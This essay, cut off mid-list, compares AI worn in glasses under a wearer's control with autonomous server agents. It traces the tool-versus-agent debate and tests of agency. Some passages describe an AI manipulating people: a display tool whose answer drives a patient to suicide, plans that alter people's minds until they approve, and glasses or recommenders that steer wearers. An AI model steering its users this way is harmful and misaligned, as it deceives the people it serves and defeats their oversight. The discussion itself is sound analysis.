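# AI worn and controlled by a person versus an autonomous artificial agent

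## The two cases and the question

An AI system can serve a person in two broad ways. It can go with her, in a pair of glasses, a pendant or an implant, and give her information that she uses or ignores. Or it can work elsewhere on a goal she has set, and take the steps itself. Engineers have pursued both aims since at least 1960, and people still disagree about whether the two differ in kind or only in degree. On the first view, they differ as binoculars differ from a scout. On the second, adding enough software to the binoculars would gradually turn them into a scout. The answer also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. If a worn system could have everything that general intelligence requires, AGI might equally be something people wear rather than the separate entity many people picture.

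### The glasses and the server

A woman wears glasses with a camera, microphones and small speakers. The glasses send what she sees and hears to an AI model, and she hears its answers through the speakers. She hears that the street on the left is quieter, that the church ahead dates from 1740, and that Thursday would suit for the meeting her colleague has just proposed. She then decides whether to turn left and whether to suggest Thursday. The AI in her glasses is a worn system, which is an AI component that a person carries on or in her body and directs. The woman is its wearer.

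The other case is a program on a server. Its owner gives it the goal of finding a conference venue under a fixed price, along with an email account, a payment account and a web browser, and leaves it alone for a day. The program searches, writes to hotels, compares the replies, drops a plan when one hotel raises its price, tries another town and pays a deposit. The owner chose the goal but none of these steps. Such a program is a separate agent, meaning an artificial system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person choosing each one.

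The same model can run in both places, but the equipment around it determines what happens to its output. The model takes in text, sound or images and computes what should follow. In the glasses, the output goes to a speaker, and nothing more happens unless the woman acts. On the server, it goes to a harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated turns. The harness executes the output as a command, adds the result to the model's next input and runs the model again, perhaps thousands of times a day. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input. The glasses have a loop too, but it runs through the woman, because the camera shows the model a different street only if she turns left.

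So the difference cannot lie in the model alone. A developer may train a model with one use in mind, but could move the same file unchanged from one setting to the other. Public argument tends to overlook this. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls that an error and insists on the reverse. Both are talking about AI in general, while the two cases suggest a narrower subject, a model together with whatever surrounds it.

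### Three questions inside one

Anyone who asks whether the two cases really differ is asking at least three things:

- **Is the AI component an agent?** The program on the server looks like one. The glasses look more like tool AI, which computes and displays options and leaves the acting to a person.
- **Is it part of the person?** Defenders of the extended mind thesis hold that objects outside the body can be literal parts of someone's mind, and glasses that she never takes off are a better candidate than a server in another country.
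- **Who controls what happens?** The woman seems to decide everything in her case, and the owner seems to have decided one thing in his.

Being an agent, being separate from a person, and being outside that person's control do not always go together. An employee is an agent and is not part of her employer, but she works under the employer's control. A pacemaker is inside the patient's chest and few people would call it an agent, but the patient does not control it beat by beat.

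Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, and in degree when both have it and one has more. A kettle at 90 degrees differs in degree from a kettle at 60. A kettle with a thermostat differs in kind from one without, since it alone can switch itself off. For the glasses and the server to differ in kind, one of them must have some property that the other lacks, and the property must bear on agency, on belonging to the person or on control. (The glasses have lenses and the server has none, but nobody cares.)

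One candidate is having a human in the loop, which here means that no consequential action happens until a person makes or approves it. Suppose the glasses change a little at a time. At first, the model drafts a message to the woman's colleague and she types it out herself. In the second version, the glasses send the message when she nods. In the third, they send it unless she objects within ten seconds, and in the last, they send it and she hears about it in the evening. She is no longer in the loop from the third version on, because a message can go out without any act of hers.

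Someone who believes in a difference in kind can point to that step. A skeptic will answer that the woman may use the nod for her employer and the ten seconds for her sister, and that a nod she gives forty times an hour is not much of a decision. I think both have a point, because each message either has the property or lacks it, but the share of messages that have it over a day can vary. A claim about a difference in kind therefore has to specify whether it applies to one action, one setting of the device, or the system as a whole.

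Designers are already working along this scale. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a scheme for AI in augmented-reality glasses, lists roles ranging from a tutor that projects arrows onto an electrical panel for a trainee, to an adviser that lays out a decision tree for an emergency doctor, to an "agentic worker" that carries out delegated tasks. Even the agentic worker has to propose actions before taking them. In the paper's example, an air traffic shift manager reviews a routing queue drafted by the AI and can reverse any clearance before it goes out.

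### Two aims since 1960

The word "cyborg" now usually means a person and a device so closely coupled that they work as one system. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed it for something narrower, an astronaut adapted to space by devices that would regulate the body without his attention. A sensor would compare his blood pressure with a reference value, and the difference would determine how much of a drug a pump released. An astronaut who had to keep checking such things himself would become "a slave to the machine", they wrote, while automatic regulation would leave him free to explore and think. They also proposed that someone on Earth or a companion on board should be able to trigger medication during a psychotic episode, since the patient might refuse it. Even in the original proposal, then, a device could be closely coupled to the body without being under the wearer's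 control.

In the same year, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a different partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). He compared it to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which are separate organisms but cannot live without each other. He had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, plotting graphs and converting units. Machines could do that work, leaving people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would also test models, run procedures and display the output. The woman with the glasses follows roughly this division of labour.

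Licklider hedged, however, saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" and that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm". He knew of the parallel effort to build machines that think alone, including a program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and Newell, Shaw and Simon's "general problem solver". He was willing to concede the distant future to such machines. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before they could do much militarily significant thinking. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also described an arrangement that he did not count as symbiosis, in which engineers had aimed at full automation, fallen short, and kept people on for the leftover jobs. Those people were there "more to help than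 to be helped", which shows that a person can be part of a system without controlling much of it.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the person a more secure role. He imagined an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect enters walls and floors, and the clerk redraws the building. The clerk also computes that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart sorted such work into processes that happen wholly within the person, processes that the artefact executes alone, and composites of the two. He held that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, tools, language, methods and training. This was an early but partial answer to the question of whether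 the machine is part of the person, since he still treated the human and the artefact as two domains of activity.

He also singled out an "executive" capability, the planning, selecting and supervising that calls up every other process at the right moment. The woman supplies it in the glasses case, while the program supplies nearly all of it in the server case once the owner has gone. This seems more likely to be a difference in kind than intelligence, which the two cases can share.

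Wearable computers brought these ideas onto the body. The earliest wearable computer listed in Rhodes's *A brief history of wearable computing* is a roulette predictor that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon invented in 1961. One person pressed buttons to record the wheel's speed, and the device sent tones to a hearing aid worn by another, who placed the bets. In 1981, while in high school, Steve Mann wired a computer into a backpack to control cameras and flash lamps. Thad Starner, a student at MIT, began to wear his computer constantly in June 1993. He was tired of having to choose between listening to a lecturer and taking notes, according to *Google Glass's Thad Starner Wears the Future* (Gorman and Bleicher, 2014).

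The theory comes from Mann (2001), who in *Wearable Computing* gave the name "humanistic intelligence" to what a person and a computer produce together when the person is in the computer's feedback loop. He preferred not to treat the wearer and computer as separate entities, and described the computer as a second brain, with each using the other as a peripheral. In a transcript from the Computer History Museum (2019), he calls the idea "human-in-the-loop AI". But his condition for control is that the wearer can override the automation at any time, for instance with a halt button, which is weaker than requiring approval in advance. If the woman falls asleep, a system that needs her approval stops, but one that she can only override keeps running.

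Starner's group let the wearable do more by itself. Their Remembrance Agent followed what the wearer was typing and reading, searched her old email and notes for related documents, and put one-line suggestions at the bottom of the display, which she could open with a keystroke or ignore. This is the glasses case in text. But in *Augmented Reality Through Wearable Computing*, Starner, Mann and colleagues also foresaw an agent that would send updates to colleagues automatically, and they wanted the Remembrance Agent to answer colleagues' queries from the public part of the wearer's files without interrupting her. A worn system that does this acts towards other people while the wearer attends to something else, so it combines the two aims in one device.

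### What exists in late 2026

As of November 2026, glasses much like the woman's are an ordinary consumer product. Warby Parker set 12 November as the preorder date for a pair built with Samsung and Google. Their camera and microphones feed Google's Gemini model through a phone, and it replies only through the speakers (Rojas, 2026, *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses*). They are due to launch in the United States and South Korea on 10 December, with the Warby Parker versions at around $395 (ChannelNews, 2026, *Samsung AI Smart Glasses Sell Out Before Launch*). Meta, which dominates the market, released a third generation of its Ray-Ban glasses and an audio-only model in September (Schoon, 2026, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*). Global shipments more than doubled in the first half of the year by Omdia's count (CNA, 2026,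 *Warby Parker bets on Google AI glasses for growth*). Counterpoint put the growth at 263 per cent and found that 96 per cent of the glasses had no display (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Captures 94% of No-Display AI Glasses Shipments in First Half*). Most wearers therefore hear an answer rather than see a list of options. Pendants with a microphone work the same way, without the camera or lenses.

Brain implants remain clinical devices for people with serious illness, and they fall into two kinds, divided by a distinction that Clynes and Kline drew unintentionally. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, on MIT's computing site, surveys both. Speech implants decode the words that a paralysed patient is trying to say and turn them into text or a synthetic voice, so the patient still chooses what to say. Kunz and colleagues (2025) built one for inner speech that starts decoding only after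 the user silently thinks a passphrase. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, which doctors use to treat Parkinson's disease, an algorithm detects a pathological brain rhythm and adjusts the current without the patient making any moment-to-moment decisions.

The other case is the autonomous agent. By late 2026, companies are using agents that work for hours on software and research tasks without anyone approving each step. Piumsomboon wrote in March that firms were tuning such agents for throughput, reliability and delegation, under human instruction for now and plausibly under supervising agents later. The glasses could also use such an agent. The woman could say "find me a venue" on her way to work, and the glasses could pass the request to a server where a program works on it all day. She would hear the same voice as when she asked for directions, but she would have chosen only the goal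 and none of the steps.

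## The dispute over tools and agents

When the glasses pass "find me a venue" to a server, the woman stops getting information and starts having things done for her. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, drew a line at that point precisely enough for others to attack it. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit that wanted to work out which goals would be safe to give a very powerful AI. Karnofsky complained that its staff assumed such an AI would have goals and act on them, when it might work more like a route planner. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, read a draft and put the part about tools among the complaints that he thought were mistaken but that the Institute had never clearly answered in writing.

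### Two programs with the same first step

The passage on tools, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, compares two programs. Both start from a data set D and a parameter P, which for a route planner might be a score that rises as the journey gets shorter. Both then calculate which action would give the highest P. In symbols:

A* = argmax P(A, D), taken over all actions A

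Here A* is the best-scoring action. The tool's second instruction is to "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", which means showing A*, its probable outcomes, and other high-scoring actions. The agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A."

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. The user can then change the settings to get a different route, print the route, or send it to her phone. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything, because neither step instructs it to maximize P in the world. It may misread a request and rank a bad route first, but nothing in either step would lead it to trick anyone. He distinguished this kind of tool, which would have no goal to contain, from "oracle AI", the Institute's term for a question-answering system.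 He thought the Institute's staff pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box.

All of this depends on calculating and executing being separable steps. If they are, programmers can always replace the instruction to execute an action with one to display it. Karnofsky thought the steps were separable in nearly all existing software. Even Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its top answers with a score for each instead of speaking one. He also suspected that intelligence works this way, by considering and scoring possible actions before taking any, though he was "not highly confident" of that. He allowed for exceptions, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, in which nobody might be able to tell where one step ends and the other begins.

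### Three ways to drive to the airport

A planner that shows a driver three routes to the airport and lets her pick one is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. In a second case, an engineer connects the planner to the car, which then drives itself along the top route. In a third, the planner still shows three routes, but the driver has taken the top one every day for two years without looking at the others.

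Only the second version requires any engineering. The code that ranks the routes can stay the same, and someone who read only that code could not tell which car it came from. But a route is only a list of turns, so to "Execute Action A" the engineer has to add a system that issues steering and braking commands many times a second, based on what the car's cameras have just recorded. Karnofsky's tool treats D as fixed, whereas a car that drives itself has to keep replacing D, and every turn of the wheel changes what the cameras record next. The second version therefore has a feedback loop that does not run through a person. Whether "the machine" has changed depends on whether the term means the planner alone, which is the same as before, or the planner and the car together, which can now drive itself.

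In the third version, only the driver's habits change. The planner is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, although the car goes down the same streets as the self-driving one. The two versions differ only when something goes wrong. If the top route crosses a closed bridge, the driver can brake, provided she is still watching the road, whereas the self-driving car stops only if its software detects the closure. If most drivers in a city behave like her, the planner's suggestions will change the traffic it measures an hour later, so a program that only displays routes can create a feedback loop too.

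The glasses are closer to this third version than they first appear. Karnofsky's tool displays the alternatives along with its top choice, while a woman who asks her glasses for directions hears one route and has to ask again to hear another. She can ignore that route, but she has fewer options than someone looking at a map.

Karnofsky did not expect many people to build the second version. He had already argued over the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype and who supported the Institute's work. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a transcript of their call, followed by weeks of emails. Karnofsky told Tallinn that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they hook the car up to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". It wasn't easy, but several companies have wanted to do it, and driverless taxis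 now carry paying passengers.

### What a display can leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky later in 2012. He pointed out that most existing software acts without anyone's approval. A computer reallocates its own memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. He added that nobody runs a factory by giving workers bracelets that blink to suggest movements. Such a bracelet would be a worn system, and Yudkowsky thought none existed because the drawbacks of a person's input usually outweigh its benefits. People think that software mostly makes suggestions because they notice the small part of it that interacts with them. This is a good argument against Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would arrive as a tool, but it doesn't undermine the definition of a tool, since a program can be a tool even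 if tools are rare.

He also criticized the display step. Real planners cannot score every possible route, so they use search methods that discard most options early, and the faster methods find a route that is only close to the best. The user therefore chooses only from the routes the search found. Explaining the choice may be harder still. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a pawn move is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a program proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, no human can check by eye that the protein will fold as predicted.

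Programmers could respond by requiring that the user understand and accept the plan. But then the program has to choose its words by their effect on her, and Yudkowsky thought the trouble would start there. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program only displays an answer, which is that he will die soon and nothing can be done. He despairs and kills himself, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

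Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, concluded that the ability to summarize was "nearly the entirety of the problem". He argued that the best plan for a large goal would be a long series of small steps, such as funding one laboratory or emailing one politician, and that the user would have to rely on the program's account of where they led. If the programmers defined a good summary as one that people would later agree was good, a plan that ended by altering people's minds until they agreed would score very well. The programmers also could not ask for several summaries and pick the best, because they would not know what was being summarized. Training the program on toy problems would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect everyone's future. Armstrong thought spot checks were the best people could manage, and he judged a tool only slightly safer than an agent.

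These examples involve extremely capable machines, but a summary can fail in much more ordinary ways. The woman learns from her glasses that the street on the left is quieter, but not that it is quiet because the pavement is closed. She makes the decision to turn left herself, but mostly because of what the summary left out.

In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky stressed that the user could add constraints and run the program again, as a driver does when the route leads to the wrong town. He told Yudkowsky that ordinary software already makes unfamiliar calculations readable, and gave the example of Google Maps, which does not plan as a person would but produces a map that people understand. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it made any given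 prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had interfaces for finding out. He later wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and that he saw no clear way to settle the disagreement.

Their examples help settle part of the dispute. Displaying an answer differs much more from executing it when the user can check the answer. A driver can compare a route with the road in front of her and decide whether to follow it, but a patient who wants a cure has to take a DNA sequence on trust because he has nothing to compare it with. One commenter on Armstrong made the related point that Karnofsky was probably imagining a more transparent and less powerful system than the one being criticized.

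Karnofsky concedes more in another answer than he seems to have intended. Critics had objected that a program may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool would take its existing data, D, as given and recommend any further collection to its user. Over time, its developers could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. But each skipped review replaces "display" with "execute" for one kind of action. The same change happens when the glasses start sending messages unless the woman objects, instead of waiting for her nod. A developer who followed this advice for long enough would end up with an agent without ever having decided to build one.

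### The same argument without the two words

Readers of the exchange tried to restate it without the words "tool" and "agent", so that nobody could rely on either word's associations. Their attempts produced three proposals, which conflict on the glasses and the server.

One reader suggested that an agent has goals of its own, while a tool has goals that someone else has set. He saw the difficulty himself. If a programmer gives two machines the same goal, it is hard to say what makes one of them a tool and the other an agent. The proposal also fails to separate the woman's glasses from the program on the server, since in each case a person set the goal. (A travel agent pursues her client's goals too, and nobody calls her a tool for that.)

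Another reader distinguished tools from agents by what the machine does with its plan. A machine asked "What's the quickest route to my house?" and one told "Take me to my house" both work out a plan, but the first reports it and the second carries it out. Replacing every "display" with "execute" would turn the first machine into the second. This is Karnofsky's definition in plainer words, and it does separate the two cases.

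The reader who had supplied the example of the sick man objected that speaking is also acting, since a machine that can predict how people will respond to its words may include that response in its calculation. The reply was that a well-built tool chooses the best option separately from how to present it. This distinction seems to me the most useful point in the discussion, because it concerns the program and would hold wherever the program ran. A route planner scores routes, not sentences. A program that scores its own sentences by what the listener will do next is steering her, even if its only output is a voice in her ear.

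### One model, in a chat window and in a harness

Karnofsky imagined programmers choosing between "display" and "execute" as they wrote the code. With language models, whoever sets up the software around the model makes that choice. Suppose the model writes an email command with a hotel's address and a polite question about prices in May. A chat window displays this text, and the user can copy it into an email or close the window. A harness treats the same text as an instruction, sends the email and returns the hotel's answer to the model.

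Tallinn had described this arrangement in 2011, in emails with Karnofsky. He pointed out that anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to a question-answering AI. The master would repeatedly query the AI for data to send to the internet to reach some goal, and then send it. A harness is a master program of this kind. Tallinn's example of a goal was removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. When he asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", doubting that a program limited to sending data could achieve as much as a well-funded person.

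Language models support the separability premise in one way and undermine it in another. Output and execution are now further apart than in the software Karnofsky knew, because a model by itself only produces text, sound or images. Inside the model, however, there is no list of actions with a score beside each. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, and no programmer wrote a step that compares one hotel with another. If the owner asks why it recommended the cheaper hotel, it generates more text, which may or may not describe the calculation that produced the first answer. A chatbot does not act, and in that respect it matches Karnofsky's tool, but it cannot display its calculation as he required, so it looks a lot like the black box he set aside as an exception.

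A chat model also does not clearly separate its answer from the way it presents the answer. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, which favours replies that people like, whereas they can build a route planner without such ratings. Even if the model does not predict anyone's reaction when it writes, its training has selected sentences for their effect on the reader.

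In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked how the 2012 forecasts had turned out. One reader thought both camps had been fairly wrong, since models had become surprisingly general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another thought developers were heading straight for the agents that the Singularity Institute had feared. Companies now run agents for hours at a time, so the second reader was closer to right. Karnofsky can still claim that general-purpose models first reached the public as something close to tools. Gwern Branwen and Armstrong have argued that tools tend to become agents, and events so far also fit their view.

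Whether a model's outputs turn into actions depends on the relation between the model and its setting, since the same model file can run in both the glasses and the server. This leaves open whether the glasses and the server differ in kind, because a relation can be all or nothing. Two people, for example, are either married or not, though examining their bodies would not show which. Settings can also differ by degree in the permissions they give a model. One harness may let it search the web, another may let it send email, and a third may let it spend money.

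The model also matters. Developers now train models on long tasks inside a harness, which makes them better at keeping to a goal and recovering from mistakes. An older chat model in the same harness might write to three hotels but fail to apply the price limit. The setting determines whether a model's output has effects without a person, but training strongly affects whether the model succeeds in booking a venue.

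### Harari and Margaryan

By 2025, the dispute had reached a wider public. In the interview that prompted Margaryan's essay of August 2025, Harari said that AI was the first technology able to "make decisions and invent new ideas by itself", and that it could take power away from people. Margaryan distinguishes three ways of talking about AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and places Harari's statements in the first group. She also objects to "collaborator", because she thinks collaboration needs partners of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. She regards AI as a tool that a person controls.

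Her reply depends on her claim that being an agent means acting with "forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity", and that machines currently can't do this. Roughly, self-reactiveness means correcting one's own course, and self-reflexivity means examining one's own thoughts and aims. The program on the server is a hard case for this claim. It compares dates before writing to hotels, which looks like forethought. It drops a plan when a hotel raises its price, which looks like self-correction. It can also produce a critique of its own plan and revise the plan accordingly.

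Margaryan could answer that these are imitations, and that the four words refer to something a conscious person does. Her essay does not argue for that reading, which also makes animals hard to classify. A cat that stalks a bird and changes direction when the bird moves is acting towards a goal, though few people would say it examines its aims. If the cat is an agent, the four-part test describes only human agency. If it isn't, "agent" has become a word for persons, and we can't infer from the claim that AI is not an agent what a program might do overnight with a payment account. Researchers have proposed more formal tests of agency, not all of which require a humanlike mind.

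Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, reaches a similar conclusion about present machines for a different reason. He argues that a living thing has its own values because it maintains and reproduces itself, while a machine expresses the priorities of its makers because it exists to produce something for them. Bruiger would call a system a true agent only if it were as autonomous as an organism. He said in 2018 that no such AI existed, though he thought one conceivable, and he doubted that a mere tool could have all the abilities people want from AGI. His test has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how reflective a program sounds. But like the proposal about whose goals a machine has, it doesn't distinguish the glasses from the server, since neither maintains itself and both serve somebody else.

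Margaryan also moves between description and recommendation, saying that AI is a tool and that it "should remain firmly under human control". The recommendation may well be right, but it would be unnecessary if being a tool were enough to guarantee control. The program on the server pays a deposit at three in the morning while its owner is asleep, and calling it a tool does not put anyone in control of it. Harari's phrase fits that program fairly well, except that the owner chose its goal. It fits the glasses badly, because an AI that tells a woman which street is quieter has decided nothing "by itself" about where she goes.

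## Tests for whether a system is an agent in its own right

Margaryan's four marks of agency are hard to check because a program that imitates forethought looks the same from the outside as one that has it. Other tests use evidence an observer can collect, such as how well a goal predicts what a system does or how the system behaves once its actions start to have different effects.

Some definitions are too loose to help. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The woman's glasses qualify because they have a camera and a speaker, but so do the server program and a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists this definition with six others, some of them narrower. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition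 requires a system to act on its environment "so as to affect what it senses in the future". The server program meets this requirement when it writes to a hotel to get a price, but the glasses don't meet it by naming a quiet street, because they don't do so to give their camera a new view.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's physical properties, for example to work out where a rock will roll. From the design stance, she uses what its makers built it to do, which is enough to predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, she asks what the thing believes and wants, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its wants if its beliefs were true. Roughly, a thing passes Dennett's test for being an agent if the intentional stance is a useful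 way to predict or explain it.

"Belief" and "desire" need not imply a conscious mind here. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of such states. It argues that, by those definitions, there are good reasons to see many AI systems as agents. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and finds that almost all of them suggest that "language agents" (roughly, language models in a harness) can have both. According to one of these theories, Robert Stalnaker's, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

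Suppose a hotel raises its price above the limit set by the server program's owner. Even without knowing how the program works, she can predict that it will drop that hotel and look for another. She only needs to assume that it has a record of the new price and a goal with a price limit. The design stance would work poorly here, because the harness's code contains nothing about hotels and nobody can predict the next email from the billions of numbers in the model.

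The intentional stance is less useful for predicting what the glasses will do. A friend can better predict what they will say next in the woman's ear if he assumes that they have an accurate picture of the two streets, which is something like a belief. But he gains little by assuming that they also have a desire, because it is enough to know that they answer what she asks. The stance can be more or less useful, so the glasses and the server program differ in degree on this test.

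The test also depends on a standard for what counts as useful. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can describe any system as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. Dennett would reply that these descriptions add nothing to the physics, but two observers with different knowledge may disagree about what a description adds.

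### Boundary, source and norms

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) looked for properties of the system itself. They set three conditions, and a system that lacks any one of them is not an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system has a boundary that makes it a distinct thing and separates it from its surroundings.
- **Being the source of its activity.** It starts and sustains its dealings with the environment and does not merely undergo them. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over.
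- **Having norms.** It has goals or standards by which its activity can succeed or fail, and it regulates its activity by them.

The verdicts differ greatly depending on how strictly one reads these conditions. On a loose reading, the server program meets all three. Its boundary includes the model, the harness and the accounts. After one instruction it originates a day's worth of steps, and it abandons plans that break the price limit. The glasses have a boundary and some standard for a good answer, but they mostly speak because the woman has asked something, so it is doubtful that they are the source of the exchange. If they warned her about a bicycle without being asked, they would meet that condition too, at least for the warning.

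Barandiaran himself reads the conditions strictly. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) holds that an individual must be the product of its own activity and must generate its own norms. A bacterium qualifies because it continually rebuilds the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water, and things go well or badly for it depending on whether it succeeds. The server program fails because it doesn't build or repair itself and its price limit came from its owner. The glasses fail for the same reasons. Under the strict reading, as under Bruiger's comparison with organisms, neither system is an agent. The reading is therefore a poor guide to which of them might spend someone's money, though it may capture what living things have that machines lack.

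### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tried to base an experiment on Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75, and on the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

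P(cheese | right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Going left gives the mouse a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese, so it should go right. Now the experimenters move the cheese, so that *q* = 0.1, and run enough trials for the mouse to learn this. The chance is now 0.30 on the right and 0.70 on the left, and a mouse that is after cheese will switch. It should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25. A clockwork mouse that always runs right does just as well in the original setup, but only by accident, and it won't switch when the setup changes.

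Two more experiments identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If they make its choice have no effect on where it ends up, it stops responding even to where the cheese is, so the cheese's location had influenced its choice only because that choice could help it get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues wrote an algorithm that runs such experiments across all the variables in a model and labels each one as a decision, a goal or neither. They proved that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that the agents always choose the best available policy. Real mice and programs do not always do so.

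An evaluator can apply the same steps to other systems by naming the action, changing what it does, letting the system detect the change, and checking whether the system's policy changes.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches on the heater when the room is at 17. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone has altered the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat leaves the heater on even as the temperature drops to 16 and then 15. It responds to temperature but not to a change in what its own switch does, so it isn't an agent.

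Kenton and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT, so applying the test to a language model takes some invention. The glasses act by producing sentences, which affect where the woman walks. Suppose she decides that she likes busy streets, so that hearing "the left is quieter" now sends her right. Glasses that only report which street is quieter will go on naming the left one, so they fail the test with respect to where she walks. But a developer could give the same model the aim of getting her to walk down quiet streets. It could then learn from the camera that its sentence was having the wrong effect, and try praising the cafés on the left. Those glasses would pass, although they would look and sound the same to a bystander. Ordinary route guidance is more like the thermostat, because it recalculates the route after a wrong turn but doesn't look for wording that she is more likely to follow.

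To test the server program, an experiment has to change what its emails do. Dropping a hotel that has raised its price is not enough to pass, because that could be a response to a reading, like a thermostat's response to the temperature. Suppose hotels start quoting higher prices to anyone who emails them than they charge on their booking pages, and the program receives several such replies. If it stops emailing and books through the pages, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions. In a second experiment, the program is told that its owner has already booked a venue and that nothing it does can change this. If it then stops checking prices, it had been tracking them for the sake of the booking. If it keeps haggling, it was following a routine. A good agent of 2026 would probably pass the first experiment, while the result of the second would depend more on the model and the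 harness.

### Does training count as adapting?

Kenton and colleagues say that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether the system under test includes the process that created it. If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have wired the switch the other way. So the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. They make the same point about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a program by rewarding good results. The training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the policy it produces usually doesn't, because it is frozen after training. They add that the relevant system for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the creation process, since simple agents get much of their direction from it.

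This matters for glasses as much as for autonomous programs. One of the paper's examples is a content recommender. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that if the developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how content sways people will change the predictions, and through them the recommendations, so the system still adapts to its own influence on people. Likewise, if a company trains the voice in its glasses on records of which sentences wearers followed, the voice and its training together are an agent with respect to what wearers do, even though the copy in any one wearer's glasses never changes.

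The term "frozen" is harder to apply to language models. The numbers in the server program's model also stay the same all day, and only the text that the harness feeds into it changes. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people usually act differently when told about a change in plain words. By that standard, a model that acts differently after its input describes a change should count too. A critic could answer that the rule from input to output has stayed the same and only the input is new. Either way, the server program can adapt without further training, which the thermostat cannot do.

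The algorithm also makes a mistake that particularly affects worn systems. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a robot that helps a person and shares her goal, it assigned all their decisions to a single agent, which they consider an error and hope to correct. Some philosophers think a device can be part of a person's mind and might welcome this result for the glasses, but the algorithm could also merge the server program with its owner if the two share a goal.

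*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that it can find an agent in one version of a causal model but not in another that is essentially the same. The paper instead proposes a continuous score based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. This brings the causal approach closer to Dennett's and makes the difference between the glasses and the server one of degree.

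### Scales of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't try to find a line between agents and everything else. They score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, and they don't require mental states like a human's:

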